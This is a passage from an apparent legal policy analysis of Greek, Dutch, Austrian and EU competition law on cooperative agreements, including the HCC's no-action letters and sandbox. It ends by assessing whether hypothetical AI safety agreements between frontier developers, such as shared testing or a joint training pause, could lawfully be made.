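The scheme also covers unilateral conduct, meaning conduct by one company alone. Article 102 TFEU and its Greek counterpart forbid a dominant company from abusing its position. Suppose one company supplies most of the glass bottles in Greece and wants to sell only to drinks makers that return their empties. A drinks maker that lost its supply might call the policy an abuse. The Austrian and Dutch models would not help the bottle maker, because it has no agreement with a competitor, but it could ask the HCC for a letter. Because Article 102 has no written exemption like the one in Article 101(3), the HCC would have to explain in the letter why the policy was not an abuse.

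### From application to supervised trial

The HCC's investigative staff, the Directorate-General for Competition, assess the application, and the president decides on it. Decision 789/2022 sets a deadline for each step:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the companies whether the application will go forward | Directorate-General | 20 working days after the complete application |
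| Recommend a letter or a refusal | Directorate-General | 3 months after that |
| Issue or refuse the letter | President | 20 days after the recommendation |

The Greek procedure should take about four and a half months, whereas the ACM promises only a reasonable time. But the Greek deadlines start only once the application is complete, and the decision sets no consequence for missing one.

The Directorate-General relies on the companies' information and need not investigate for itself. It can recommend approving only part of a plan, or approving it with conditions. If the president decides against a letter, the HCC informs the companies without assessing the merits of their application, so they may not learn what to change.

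The decision recommends that companies with a sustainability plan apply through the sandbox platform, while others can apply by email. In its 2021 proposal, the HCC planned to open the platform to selected industries each year and to appoint "sustainability advocates" to help applicants. Companies would first discuss their idea informally, then submit basic information, and finally provide full studies. The HCC would judge each plan by its effect on competition and by a set of sustainability indicators.

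Under the proposal, if a plan raised a specific competition problem, the companies could carry it out for a limited period while the HCC monitored them. The HCC might test the plan's effects on the market, impose obligations and hold regular meetings to discuss progress. The HCC compared this supervision to the procedure in which a company under investigation promises to change its behaviour, except that companies in the sandbox would not face the threat of an infringement decision.

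Little of this is in Decision 789/2022. The president can attach conditions and an end date to a letter, but the decision does not specify how often companies must report, what the HCC should measure, or when a trial has succeeded. It is also unclear whether the trial takes place in the sandbox. According to the 2021 proposal, companies leave the sandbox after carrying out their plan, but according to the platform, they leave after the assessment and then carry out the plan.

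The HCC's sandbox is also less permissive than its name suggests. It is mostly a place to submit an application and discuss it. It suspends no rules, and the HCC stressed that companies cannot use it to avoid competition law.

### Washing machines and catering plastics

The HCC gave six examples of plans that companies might submit and sketched tentative decisions, which show how it would separate useful restrictions from unnecessary ones.

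In the first example, two Greek manufacturers want to develop washing machines that use less energy. They agree to stop making their older, less efficient models. They also agree to divide the customers for the new machines, with company A selling to households and company B to businesses. Other companies import both old and new types of machine.

The HCC might accept the agreement to stop making old models, even though it limits production. If company A stopped alone, customers who want a cheap machine could switch to company B. The imports protect customers, who can still buy other brands. But they also weaken the environmental benefit, because customers can still buy cheap, inefficient machines from abroad. The HCC does not discuss this loss of environmental benefit.

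Dividing the customers is harder to defend. It saves no electricity, though the companies say it would help them promote the machines. A hotel that wanted a Greek machine could buy only from company B, which would have less reason to keep its price down. The HCC says this part might be disproportionate "at first glance". That is mild, since an agreement between competitors to share customers is normally a restriction by object. The HCC also calls the arrangement a "vertical" restraint, a term for agreements between suppliers and their buyers, although the two manufacturers are direct competitors.

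The president could solve the problem by issuing a letter for the first part only. The two Greek companies might have more trouble getting that far, because they would have to explain what new legal question their plan raised. In its note to the OECD, the HCC cited a Commission decision from 2000 on a very similar agreement, in which washing machine manufacturers stopped making and importing inefficient models.

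The 2022 law that introduced no-action letters also created another risk for companies that might seek one. Under the new Article 1A, a company may not invite another to join an agreement whose object is to restrict competition by fixing prices, dividing markets, or limiting production, technological development or investment. Company A could therefore be taking a legal risk when it first suggests the plan to company B, before either has contacted the HCC. Article 1A exempts companies with a turnover below €50 million and fewer than 250 employees. It also allows an invitation that meets conditions similar to those in Article 101(3), but company A would have to judge for itself whether its invitation met them. An AI developer that proposed a joint pause to Greek competitors would also face the question of whether its invitation was legal.

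In the second example, the two largest makers of plastic products for caterers agree to tie their products to a new recycling service, which rewards customers with discounts. The service could lead to the reuse of half the plastic. The HCC sees significant harm to competition. A caterer that needs cups gets the recycling service with them, so an independent recycler may have few customers left, and the discounts make customers even harder to win over.

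The HCC suggests a strict time limit on the tie, which would let the companies establish the service but later give other recyclers a chance to enter. Suppose the tie costs caterers €2 million a year, while the recycling service gives them €1.5 million a year in discounts and other benefits. If the tie is permanent, caterers lose a net €0.5 million a year. If it ends after three years but the service continues for ten, the tie costs them €6 million in total and the service gives them €15 million in benefits.

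This works only if the service continues without the tie and there are still competitors able to enter. After three years without customers, the independent recyclers may have closed. The HCC also mentions opening the system to third parties. That would address the danger more directly if, for example, other recyclers could collect the plastic from the start. The HCC doesn't say how long the time limit should be or how it would weigh recycling against competition.

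Only one of the other four examples is specifically about small companies. In it, the companies want to share machines that do less harm to the environment, and the HCC sees no significant effect on competition. The agreement might even be too small for Article 101 to apply. The companies the HCC designed the scheme for may therefore have little need for it.

### When the HCC can change its mind

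The president can revoke a letter at any stage, on the recommendation of the Directorate-General, for any of these reasons:

- The HCC learns of new facts or legal developments that materially affect its assessment, including court rulings and changes in the market.
- The facts on which the letter was based change.
- The companies provided false or misleading information.

A company can therefore lose its letter without doing anything wrong. If the importers of washing machines left Greece, customers could choose only between the two domestic manufacturers, and the HCC could revoke a letter it had been right to issue. It must tell the companies without delay, but the decision does not guarantee them time to adapt.

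The HCC can also investigate the same conduct again without revoking the letter first, especially after a complaint. A new court ruling can end the letter's protection even if the facts have not changed, so the HCC overstates that protection when it says in the decision that a letter creates legal certainty for as long as the facts stay the same.

The ACM promises not to fine companies that followed its guidance in good faith, but the HCC makes no such promise. The HCC's no-action letter also does not establish that the conduct is lawful. Courts and other competition authorities may take the letter into account but can reach a different conclusion, and the companies remain responsible for assessing their own conduct. According to Ysewyn, the letter protects only activities in Greece.

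### No published letter

The Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) has to publish a non-confidential version of every no-action letter on its website. In April 2026 its *No-action letter* page, the most likely place for them, showed Decision 789/2022 but no letters. The sandbox platform showed no cases in August 2026. It still contained dummy Latin text and an empty "our clients" section, apparently left over from a website template, which suggests that the platform is not heavily used.

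The HCC has therefore probably issued no letters, although it may have published one elsewhere or be late in publishing it. Neither page gives the number of applications. The duty to publish covers only letters, so companies may have applied and then withdrawn or been refused without any public record.

The HCC is not known to have explained the lack of letters, but Greek lawyers have pointed to weaknesses that could deter applicants. Karagiannis (2024), in *The Modernisation of Greek Competition Law*, agreed with commentators who considered the letters limited in scope, and noted that they bind neither the HCC nor the courts.

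The criteria may discourage companies with harmless plans from applying, because they have no difficult legal question to submit. Companies with risky plans may also be discouraged, because they have to give the HCC internal documents that it may use in a later investigation if they withdraw the application. Most of the published Dutch approvals went to plans that needed no special treatment, and the Greek criteria would exclude many of those. This would explain much of why the Netherlands has at least 17 approvals and Greece has none known, even if companies in both countries were equally worried about cartel law.

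A change of leadership could also affect the scheme, because the president has wide discretion over the letters and could stop issuing them without any change to the law. Ioannis Lianos was president when the HCC adopted the decision and opened the platform. In August 2026 the platform still displayed a message signed by Lianos as president, and nothing on it indicated a later change in policy.

The latest reform of the competition act, Law 5255/2025 of November 2025, appears not to have changed the rules on no-action letters. *Key Amendments To Law 3959/2011, Including Modernization Of Greek Merger Control* (Androulakakis, 2025) lists new rules on mergers, higher fines for obstructing the HCC, and permission for the HCC to use AI, but no change to Article 37A. The higher fines could still affect applicants. Under Decision 789/2022, a company that does not answer the HCC's questions in time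 loses its chance of a letter, and the HCC can now also fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide turnover for failing to provide information.

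## How far EU law lets a national exemption reach

Austria, the Netherlands and Greece can each decide how to apply their own cartel law, but none can change Article 101. Article 101 covers agreements that may affect trade between EU member states, which almost any agreement between frontier AI developers would.

### When Article 101 applies

Article 101 covers only agreements that may affect trade between member states. Under the European Commission's guidelines, *Leitlinien über den Begriff der Beeinträchtigung des zwischenstaatlichen Handels* (2004), an agreement meets this test if it will probably influence the pattern of that trade, whether directly or indirectly, actually or potentially. An authority therefore doesn't have to prove that trade has changed. The influence need not be harmful either, so an agreement that increases trade between Austria and Germany can also meet the test.

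The effect must be appreciable. The Commission presumes that an agreement between competitors has no appreciable effect if their combined share of any affected market is at most 5% and their combined EU turnover in the products concerned is at most €40 million a year. The Austrian laundries could not use this presumption because they would have far more than 5% of their local market. They could still argue that hotels in their valley never send sheets abroad and that no foreign laundry wants to serve them. That argument would probably fail if the river ran along the German border.

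As Mondaq's *Commission guidelines on the effect on trade concept* explains, the effect-on-trade test is jurisdictional. It determines only which law applies, and a harmless agreement can meet it. The test applies to the agreement as a whole, so companies cannot take out one local clause and have it judged under national law alone.

AI developers sell the same models over the internet in every member state, and OpenAI and Anthropic serve their European customers through Irish subsidiaries. If these two companies agreed with Google to delay a new model only in Austria, Article 101 would apply, because Austrian customers would lose a service supplied from another member state and the agreement would cover a whole country. An agreement between two small software firms in Tyrol that adapt an existing model for local hotels might fall outside Article 101, but it would do little to make frontier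 models safer.

### Stricter and more lenient national law

When a national authority or court applies its own cartel law to an agreement that may affect trade, it must also apply Article 101. Article 3(1) of Regulation 1/2003, which also abolished advance approval, imposes this duty (EUR-Lex, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003*, 2003). If the two laws lead to different results, the rule that resolves the conflict depends on which law is stricter.

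Under Article 3(2), national competition law may not forbid an agreement that does not restrict competition under Article 101(1), that meets the four conditions of Article 101(3), or that falls under a block exemption, an EU regulation exempting a whole category of agreements. In a 2001 staff paper, available from the Council of the European Union, the Commission justified the rule by the need for a level playing field, so that a company whose agreement is lawful under EU law would not have to redesign it for each country.

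The primacy of EU law limits more lenient national law such as the Austrian exemption, which Article 3(2) does not cover. Under this principle, EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Article 101 applies directly in every member state, and a national parliament cannot set it aside. Max-EuP 2012's *Competition Law (Relationship between European and National Law)* notes that EU law long had no express rules on such conflicts, but the Court of Justice had already applied primacy to cartel law in 1969, well before the regulation.

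| | The agreement affects trade between member states | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| National law forbids it, but it meets the standards of Article 101 | lawful, because of Article 3(2) | unlawful |
| National law allows it, but it fails the standards of Article 101 | unlawful, because of primacy | lawful |

The Austrian exemption makes a difference only in the bottom right-hand cell.

Companies that rely on a lenient national law can still be fined. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled on a consortium of Italian match manufacturers that shared out production under an Italian law. It held that the Italian competition authority had to disregard the law if it conflicted with the EU cartel ban. The authority could not fine the companies for past conduct that the law had required, but it could fine them for conduct the law had only encouraged or made easier, as long as it took the law into account.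 The Austrian exemption does not require companies to cooperate, so companies that rely on it and breach the EU ban could be fined, though the authority would have to take the exemption into account.

Calling an AI safety exemption a public safety law would not stop Article 101 from applying to the agreements it covers. Under Article 3(3), the rules in Article 3 do not prevent a member state from applying national laws that mainly pursue a different objective from EU competition law. But if such a law conflicts with Article 101, EU law still has primacy.

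Companies could also argue that an agreement in the public interest falls outside Article 101(1), as the HCC suggested in its sandbox proposal. The Court of Justice accepted such an argument in 2002 for a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants. But in three judgments on sport in December 2023, it held that the argument cannot be used for restrictions by object. The Greek washing machine makers could not use it to defend dividing their customers, and AI developers could use it for a joint pause only if the pause was not a restriction by object.

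### The freight forwarders who had a ruling

In 1994 a group of Austrian freight forwarders set up a conference to coordinate their rates for consolidated shipments, which combine goods from several customers. They made the venture conditional on approval by the Austrian Cartel Court, and in 1996 the court declared it a "minor cartel" under Austrian law. A specialist competition law firm also considered it lawful.

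In October 2007 the Commission announced that it had made surprise visits to freight forwarders. The BWB later took Schenker and 30 other members of the conference to court. The Higher Regional Court in Vienna found that the conference had no effect on trade between member states. It also found the companies not at fault because they had relied on the 1996 ruling and on legal advice. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether such reliance protects a company from a fine.

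A company cannot defend a breach of EU competition law by saying that a national authority had cleared its conduct, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013). To claim a "legitimate expectation", meaning that it was entitled to rely on an official assurance, a company needs a precise assurance from the competent authority. National authorities cannot give one about EU competition law, because they have no power to decide that a company has not infringed it. The Cartel Court had also examined the conference under Austrian law only. A lawyer's advice is no defence either, which Sanchez-Graells (2013) summed up for the profession as "Your (legal) opinion is worthless" in *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*.

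The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed a test more generous to companies. According to European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013), it would have let a company rely on a national decision if, among other conditions, the decision was based on all the relevant information and was not manifestly wrong, and the company had acted in good faith. Companies that describe their plan to the ACM fully and honestly would have a good chance of meeting those conditions. The Court instead asked whether a company "cannot be unaware of the anti-competitive nature of its conduct", even if it does not know that it is breaking the law.

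A Dutch opinion gives no immunity from a Commission fine, and neither does a Greek no-action letter. The ACM told Shell and TotalEnergies that their joint sale of carbon storage was lawful under European as well as Dutch rules, but the Commission could still have fined them if it had disagreed. An opinion or no-action letter might reduce a fine, because the Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines treat encouragement or authorisation by a public authority as a mitigating factor.

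*Schenker* also bears on the ACM's promise not to fine companies that follow its guidance in good faith. The Court held that a national authority that finds an infringement may waive the fine only in exceptional situations, such as when a company's cooperation was decisive in exposing a cartel. The Court did not decide whether relying on an authority's own guidance could also qualify. The promise will probably hold as long as the ACM wants to keep it, but a competitor or customer might challenge it in court.

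### Only the Commission can clear an agreement

Two years before *Schenker*, the Court had decided that national authorities cannot clear companies under EU law. The Polish competition authority investigated the dominant telephone company, Telekomunikacja Polska, and found no abuse of its position. It declared that the company had not broken Polish law, but closed the EU part of the case without ruling on it. Tele2 Polska, a competitor, challenged the decision, and two Polish courts held that the authority should have ruled on EU law too.

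In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 3 May 2011* (2011), the Court of Justice sided with the authority. Article 5 of Regulation 1/2003 allows national authorities to order companies to end an infringement, impose interim measures, accept commitments and impose fines. If the conditions for a prohibition are not met, they can decide only that there are "no grounds for action on their part". The Court reasoned that a national clearance might prevent the Commission from finding an infringement later. The case concerned abuse of dominance, but the Court also applied this reasoning to Article 101.

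National authorities can decide that a company has broken EU competition law but not that it hasn't, which Solicitors Journal's *Ignorance is bliss* called "a one-way street". According to Mondaq's *EU antitrust proceedings and national competition authorities*, a decision that there are no grounds for action is not a ruling on the merits and leaves the Commission and other national authorities free to act.

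The HCC must word its letters especially carefully because Greek rules require it to explain why an agreement is outside the cartel ban or meets the conditions for an exemption. That explanation looks much like the finding that the Court reserved for the Commission. The HCC can comply with *Tele2 Polska* if it states only that it sees no grounds for action. It has that power only where the conditions for a prohibition are not met, so the power would be a weak basis for tolerating an agreement that the HCC believed to be unlawful but useful.

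The ACM's policy rule fits the judgment better because it governs which cases the ACM investigates. The 2019 EU directive on national competition authorities requires member states to let their administrative authorities set priorities. The ACM can go further in its informal opinions and call a plan lawful, because these are not formal decisions.

The Commission can also take over a case. Once it opens proceedings, national authorities lose their power to apply Article 101 to the agreement. The Commission considers itself particularly well placed to act when an agreement affects competition in more than three member states, as any agreement between the leading AI developers would. National authorities must inform the Commission at least 30 days before they forbid an agreement or accept commitments. They do not have to inform it before sending companies a favourable letter, so if the Commission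 has not acted against an agreement, it may simply not know about it.

### Carmakers that agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust

In July 2021 the Commission fined carmakers for technical cooperation alone. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held regular meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needs a larger AdBlue tank or more frequent refills.

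From June 2009 to October 2014 the companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. According to the Commission's press release, reprinted as EACCNY's *Antitrust*, this removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object because Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. It therefore did not have to show that the agreement had made any car pollute more.

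The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had reduced the total by 20%, from about €1.09 billion, because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on a restriction of technical development. Earlier cases had concerned conduct such as price fixing or market sharing (Euronews, 2021). Now that the precedent exists, other companies cannot expect the same discount.

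Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* reports that in 2019 the Commission also suspected the companies of delaying particle filters for petrol cars. The Commission later dropped this accusation for lack of evidence. The companies settled the rest of the case, so the decision is weaker authority than a court judgment would be.

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. This letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), covers eight activities:

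| Cooperation | Why the department did not pursue it |
|---|---|
| Developing a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company adapted the software to its own cars |
| Focusing joint development on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardising the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Writing common specifications for parts | These were minimum requirements, and each company could demand more |
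| Discussing quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could offer one product for all the cars |
| Discussing warnings to refill the tank | Buyers did not appear to choose cars by this feature |
| Discussing a refilling network | The companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Preparing a joint position on future laws | It served only to influence legislation |

The companies could standardise the neck of the AdBlue tank, which made refilling easier and did not appear to make the system less effective. They could not standardise the tank's size, because agreeing on it let each company know how far its rivals would go on a feature that mattered to customers and affected air pollution.

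By this logic, AI developers have more room to agree on a minimum level of safety testing than on a maximum. A joint pause is harder to classify. It limits technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did, but it aims to increase safety, whereas the carmakers avoided competing to make cleaner cars. The Court of Justice made clear in 2008 that an agreement with a good aim can still be a restriction by object. That case concerned Irish beef processors who had agreed to reduce overcapacity in a struggling industry.

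### What the Horizontal Guidelines allow

The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines of 2023 give companies more help with standards than with any other kind of sustainability agreement. A sustainability standard might require manufacturers to phase out a pollutant or use less packaging. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets six conditions:

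- The process for setting the standard is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
- Companies that do not want to take part have no obligation to comply.
- Participants remain free to adopt a higher standard.
- They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard objectively requires.
- Outsiders can adopt the standard later, on non-discriminatory terms.
- The standard does not lead to a significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

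A standard that fails one of the safe harbour's conditions can still be lawful, but the companies have to assess its effects individually. The safe harbour does not cover a disguised cartel. For example, an agreement among manufacturers to pass on the cost of new packaging to their customers would be a restriction by object.

The leading AI developers together would exceed the 20% limit, so their standard would have to avoid significantly affecting price or quality. They would also have to persuade the Commission that AI safety is a sustainability goal. The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but does not mention AI safety. The developers could instead rely on the guidelines' general chapter on standards, which has similar openness requirements but does not require a sustainability goal.

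An agreement that restricts competition needs an exemption, and the guidelines distinguish three kinds of benefit that can count towards consumers' fair share. The first, individual use value, is what buyers gain from using the product, such as better quality or lower running costs. The second, individual non-use value, is what they are willing to pay because the product is better for others. The 82 cents that the ACM calculated for the Chicken of Tomorrow was mostly of this kind. The companies need solid evidence of what their customers want.

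Collective benefits go to a wider group, whether or not its members value them when they shop. They count only if the buyers substantially overlap with that group or form part of it, and only the buyers' share counts. The Commission gives the example of drivers who buy cleaner fuel and, as residents, breathe the cleaner air. But people who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton rarely live where the cotton grows, so the benefit to the land there is not a collective benefit for them. It can still count as non-use value if they are willing to pay for it.

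The van makers from the beginning can now add up all three benefits. Their agreement costs buyers €50 million a year. Buyers save €30 million in fuel, and suppose they would also pay €10 million for cleaner air for other people. Their own 1% share of the €200 million clean-air benefit adds €2 million. The total is €42 million, so the agreement still fails. If buyers made up 5% of the residents, their share would be €10 million, and the agreement would just meet the requirement that buyers are no worse off overall. The makers would have to make sure that the survey had not already counted the buyers' own clean air.

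Companies claiming collective benefits must also show that the benefits have occurred or are likely to occur, identify who receives them, and work out how much goes to the buyers. For an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe, it would be easy to show that the buyers are among those who benefit, but much harder to show that the benefits are likely.

The guidelines bind the Commission, but not national authorities or courts, so the ACM followed them by choice.

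### Relief at EU level

The EU can offer companies some forms of relief that a member state cannot:

| Instrument | Who can start it | Does the fair share condition apply? | Does it bind national courts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance letter | the companies | yes | no |
| Article 10 decision | the Commission | yes, if the agreement needs an exemption | yes |
| Block exemption | the Commission, if the Council has authorised it | yes, for the category as a whole | yes |
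| Agricultural exclusion | already in force for farm producers | no | yes |

A 2022 Commission notice allows companies to ask for informal guidance on new or unresolved questions under Articles 101 and 102. The Commission decides which questions are worth answering, sets itself no deadline and does not answer hypothetical questions. It issued its first two letters under the notice in July 2025, almost three years later. One was about port terminal operators that wanted to cooperate in buying electric equipment for moving containers, and the other was about carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. The Commission had no concerns about either plan, provided that the companies kept to certain safeguards. Both plans dealt with what the companies bought, which made them much less risky than an agreement about which products to release.

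Under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. National courts cannot contradict such a decision, so it would protect the companies from lawsuits across the EU. The regulation's preamble reserves this power for exceptional cases, particularly new types of agreement that existing case law has not settled. That would suit AI safety well, but companies cannot apply for a decision. Chillin'Competition's *The Perverse Effects of the Court's Ruling in Tele2 Polska* (2011) noted that the Commission had never adopted one, and it is not known to have done so since.

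Block exemptions give similar protection to any company that meets their terms. The exemption for joint research and development has a 25% market share limit and does not cover agreements that stop the parties from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint project ends. A 1971 Council regulation also authorises the Commission to adopt block exemptions for agreements on standards, but the Commission has not done so. It would have to be sufficiently certain that the category of agreements it exempted would normally meet the four conditions.

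Agriculture has the widest exclusion. Since December 2021, Article 210a of Regulation 1308/2013 has excluded from Article 101(1) certain sustainability agreements that farm producers make among themselves or with processors and shops. The agreements must aim for a standard higher than the law requires on the environment, pesticides, antibiotic resistance, or animal health and welfare. Every restriction must be indispensable to reaching that standard, but the parties do not have to show that buyers receive a fair share of the benefits.

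The Chicken of Tomorrow, which involved poultry farmers as well as supermarkets, might have qualified if the rule had existed at the time. The ACM would then have asked whether the restrictions were indispensable, and would not have decided the case on the gap between 82 cents and €1.46.

Producers can ask the Commission for an opinion, which it must give within four months of receiving a complete request. In July 2025 it issued a favourable opinion on a plan by wine producers in Occitanie, France, to agree on guide prices for wine that meets environmental standards. Competition authorities can still stop or change an agreement if necessary to prevent the exclusion of competition.

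The EU could adopt this exclusion because, under Article 42 TFEU, the competition rules apply to farm products only to the extent that the European Parliament and the Council decide. The treaty has no such provision for software. Article 103 allows the Council to define how Article 101 applies in particular industries, but only to give effect to the principles of Articles 101 and 102, so it is a much less certain basis for removing the fair share condition.

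### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

The European Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003. According to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), it consulted the public from 10 July to 2 October 2025, mainly on how to speed up enforcement and improve cooperation with national authorities and courts. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports that 73 companies, law firms, associations and others responded.

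MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, consult the European Parliament late in the year and reach agreement among member states from 2027. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have published it, so the existing regulation still applies and probably will for at least another year.

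The International Center for Law & Economics objected that Article 3 of the regulation is strict about national rules on agreements but lets member states adopt tougher rules on dominant companies, and it suggested greater harmonisation. A reform could instead give national authorities the power to clear agreements, which would reverse the result of *Tele2 Polska*. Such a reform still could not let a member state permit what Article 101 forbids, because a regulation cannot override the treaty.

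## Four AI safety agreements tested under the three models

No known decision or opinion from the three authorities concerns an agreement between AI developers. Their answer would depend heavily on what the developers promised each other. Here are four invented agreements between the leading developers, starting with the mildest:

- Warning agreement: each developer tells the others within two days if it discovers an attack on its models, or if it finds that one of its models can do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen. It sends only technical details, and each company decides alone how to respond.
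- Testing agreement: each developer runs the same published tests before releasing a model and installs minimum safeguards, such as monitoring for attempts to build weapons. Any developer can join, nobody has to, and members can do more than the minimum.
- Joint delay: an independent evaluator runs the tests. If a model fails, its developer holds it back until it passes. The other developers hold back models of similar ability for up to 90 days while they look for the same problem.
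- Training pause: the developers stop all training runs above a certain size for six months, and inspectors check their data centres.

All four agreements resemble existing proposals. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, listed data that companies could share to stop distillation, including account details, network origins and hashed prompts. A hashed prompt is a scrambled version of a user's text that another company can match to identical text but cannot read.

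The joint delay is a milder form of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead describes it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops both training and releasing it. The other developers do the same with similar models, and nobody publishes related research. They all resume once they understand the danger and meet certain safety thresholds.

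### Could the developers lawfully pause together?

In *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily stop if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. This offer is a prediction about its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has built.

Anthropic wants well-resourced developers in several countries to pause under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others have done so. They must also agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic admits that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. A pause by one company alone would mostly change which developer leads.

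Felstead (2026) replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might forbid what Anthropic had offered. US courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal "per se", meaning without hearing the justification. A joint pause has that form. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would make the pause work better but not make it less suspicious, because they are all evidence of an agreement.

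Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise a pause, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk in the US, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The developers sign a contract with each other | High, because they agree to limit output |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds up another's product |
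| A law requires the pause | None |

Even if a court agreed to hear the developers' reasons, it might not accept safety as one. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US antitrust statute. The developers would be making a similar argument, that competition makes their product dangerous.

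However, Felstead notes in the longer paper that courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement automatically when they have little experience with agreements of its type. A court might also be more sympathetic if an independent test triggered the pause and most of the potential victims were not customers. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

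A less clear-cut version of the question reached a court in September 2026. The four subscribers who sued over the call for a slowdown treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses, and it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Stan also reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

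In the essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs use that request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, though they also say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption. If a court accepted the request as evidence of this, a developer would be safer keeping quiet about its legal doubts than raising them with the government.

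The case may not settle whether a training pause is lawful, because the companies can argue that a few public statements of support are not an agreement. Developers who had signed a pause and let inspectors into their data centres could not make that argument.

Regulators have not settled the question either. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) noted that nobody had asked the European Commission for clearance.

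Amodei has since turned to legislation, which Felstead considers the option with no antitrust risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including pacing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

European law leaves slightly more room for a pause than US law, because companies can in theory justify even a restriction by object. But a training pause limits technical development, and the Commission fined the carmakers for doing that.

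### How the agreements fare

As written, neither the Austrian exemption nor the Dutch environmental-damage route covers AI safety. The table therefore replaces "ecological" with "safety" in the Austrian test, and environmental damage with serious harm from AI in the Dutch one. It also leaves out effect on trade, which would rule out the Austrian exemption for all four agreements.

| Agreement | Austrian test | Dutch binding-rule route | Dutch damage route | Greek no-action letter |
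|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning agreement | Passes, if it needs an exemption at all | No, the law does not require it | Not needed | Possible, but the question may be too easy |
| Testing agreement | Passes for safeguards beyond the legal minimum | Only for precise duties that authorities do not fully enforce | No concrete policy goal | Good chance |
| Joint delay | Depends on the proof | No, it goes beyond the law | No concrete policy goal | Possible, but uncertain |
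| Training pause | Probably fails | No, it goes beyond the law | No concrete policy goal | Unlikely |

The warning agreement could affect competition, because a warning about a dangerous capability, unlike one about an attack, gives rivals information about the developer. If OpenAI reports that an unreleased model can hack into banks, Google learns how far OpenAI has got. Google might then speed up its own work, or slow down because it is ahead. A neutral body could remove the company's name before passing on the warning, but there are so few leading developers that the others might guess which one it was.

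With that precaution, the agreement would probably not restrict competition appreciably. The ACM could confirm this through informal guidance, as it did for the shipbuilders' data formats, without using either of its special routes. In Greece the developers could cite public security, but they would have to show that their plan raised a new or difficult legal problem, which would be harder the more carefully they designed it.

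The developers should also each decide for themselves whether to block an attacker. If one company reports a suspicious customer and all of them close that customer's accounts, they have organised a boycott like that of the garden centres, and would need equally careful rules for deciding who is guilty.

The testing agreement does well because it sets a minimum and leaves everyone free to exceed it. In Greece it raises a question that no authority has examined, so it would probably meet the criterion that the warning agreement has trouble meeting. The HCC could explain in its letter that an open, voluntary standard is outside the cartel ban, without having to put a value on safety.

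The same agreement fails the Dutch damage route because AI has no equivalent of the national carbon dioxide target that the five manufacturers in the ACM's example could point to. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks from their most powerful models, but it doesn't set a level or a deadline. The joint delay and the training pause have the same problem. A government could solve it by adopting a target, but it would first need a way to measure the risk.

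The Austrian test is harder for the joint delay to meet than for the other two milder agreements, because the BWB requires an improvement, such as the laundries' filters, and waiting is not one. The developers would have to rely on the repairs they make during the delay, which is plausible because the failed test shows them what to repair. The training pause only gives safety researchers more time, and the developers could not say in advance what the researchers would achieve. The BWB also doesn't expect companies to be able to justify restrictions by object.

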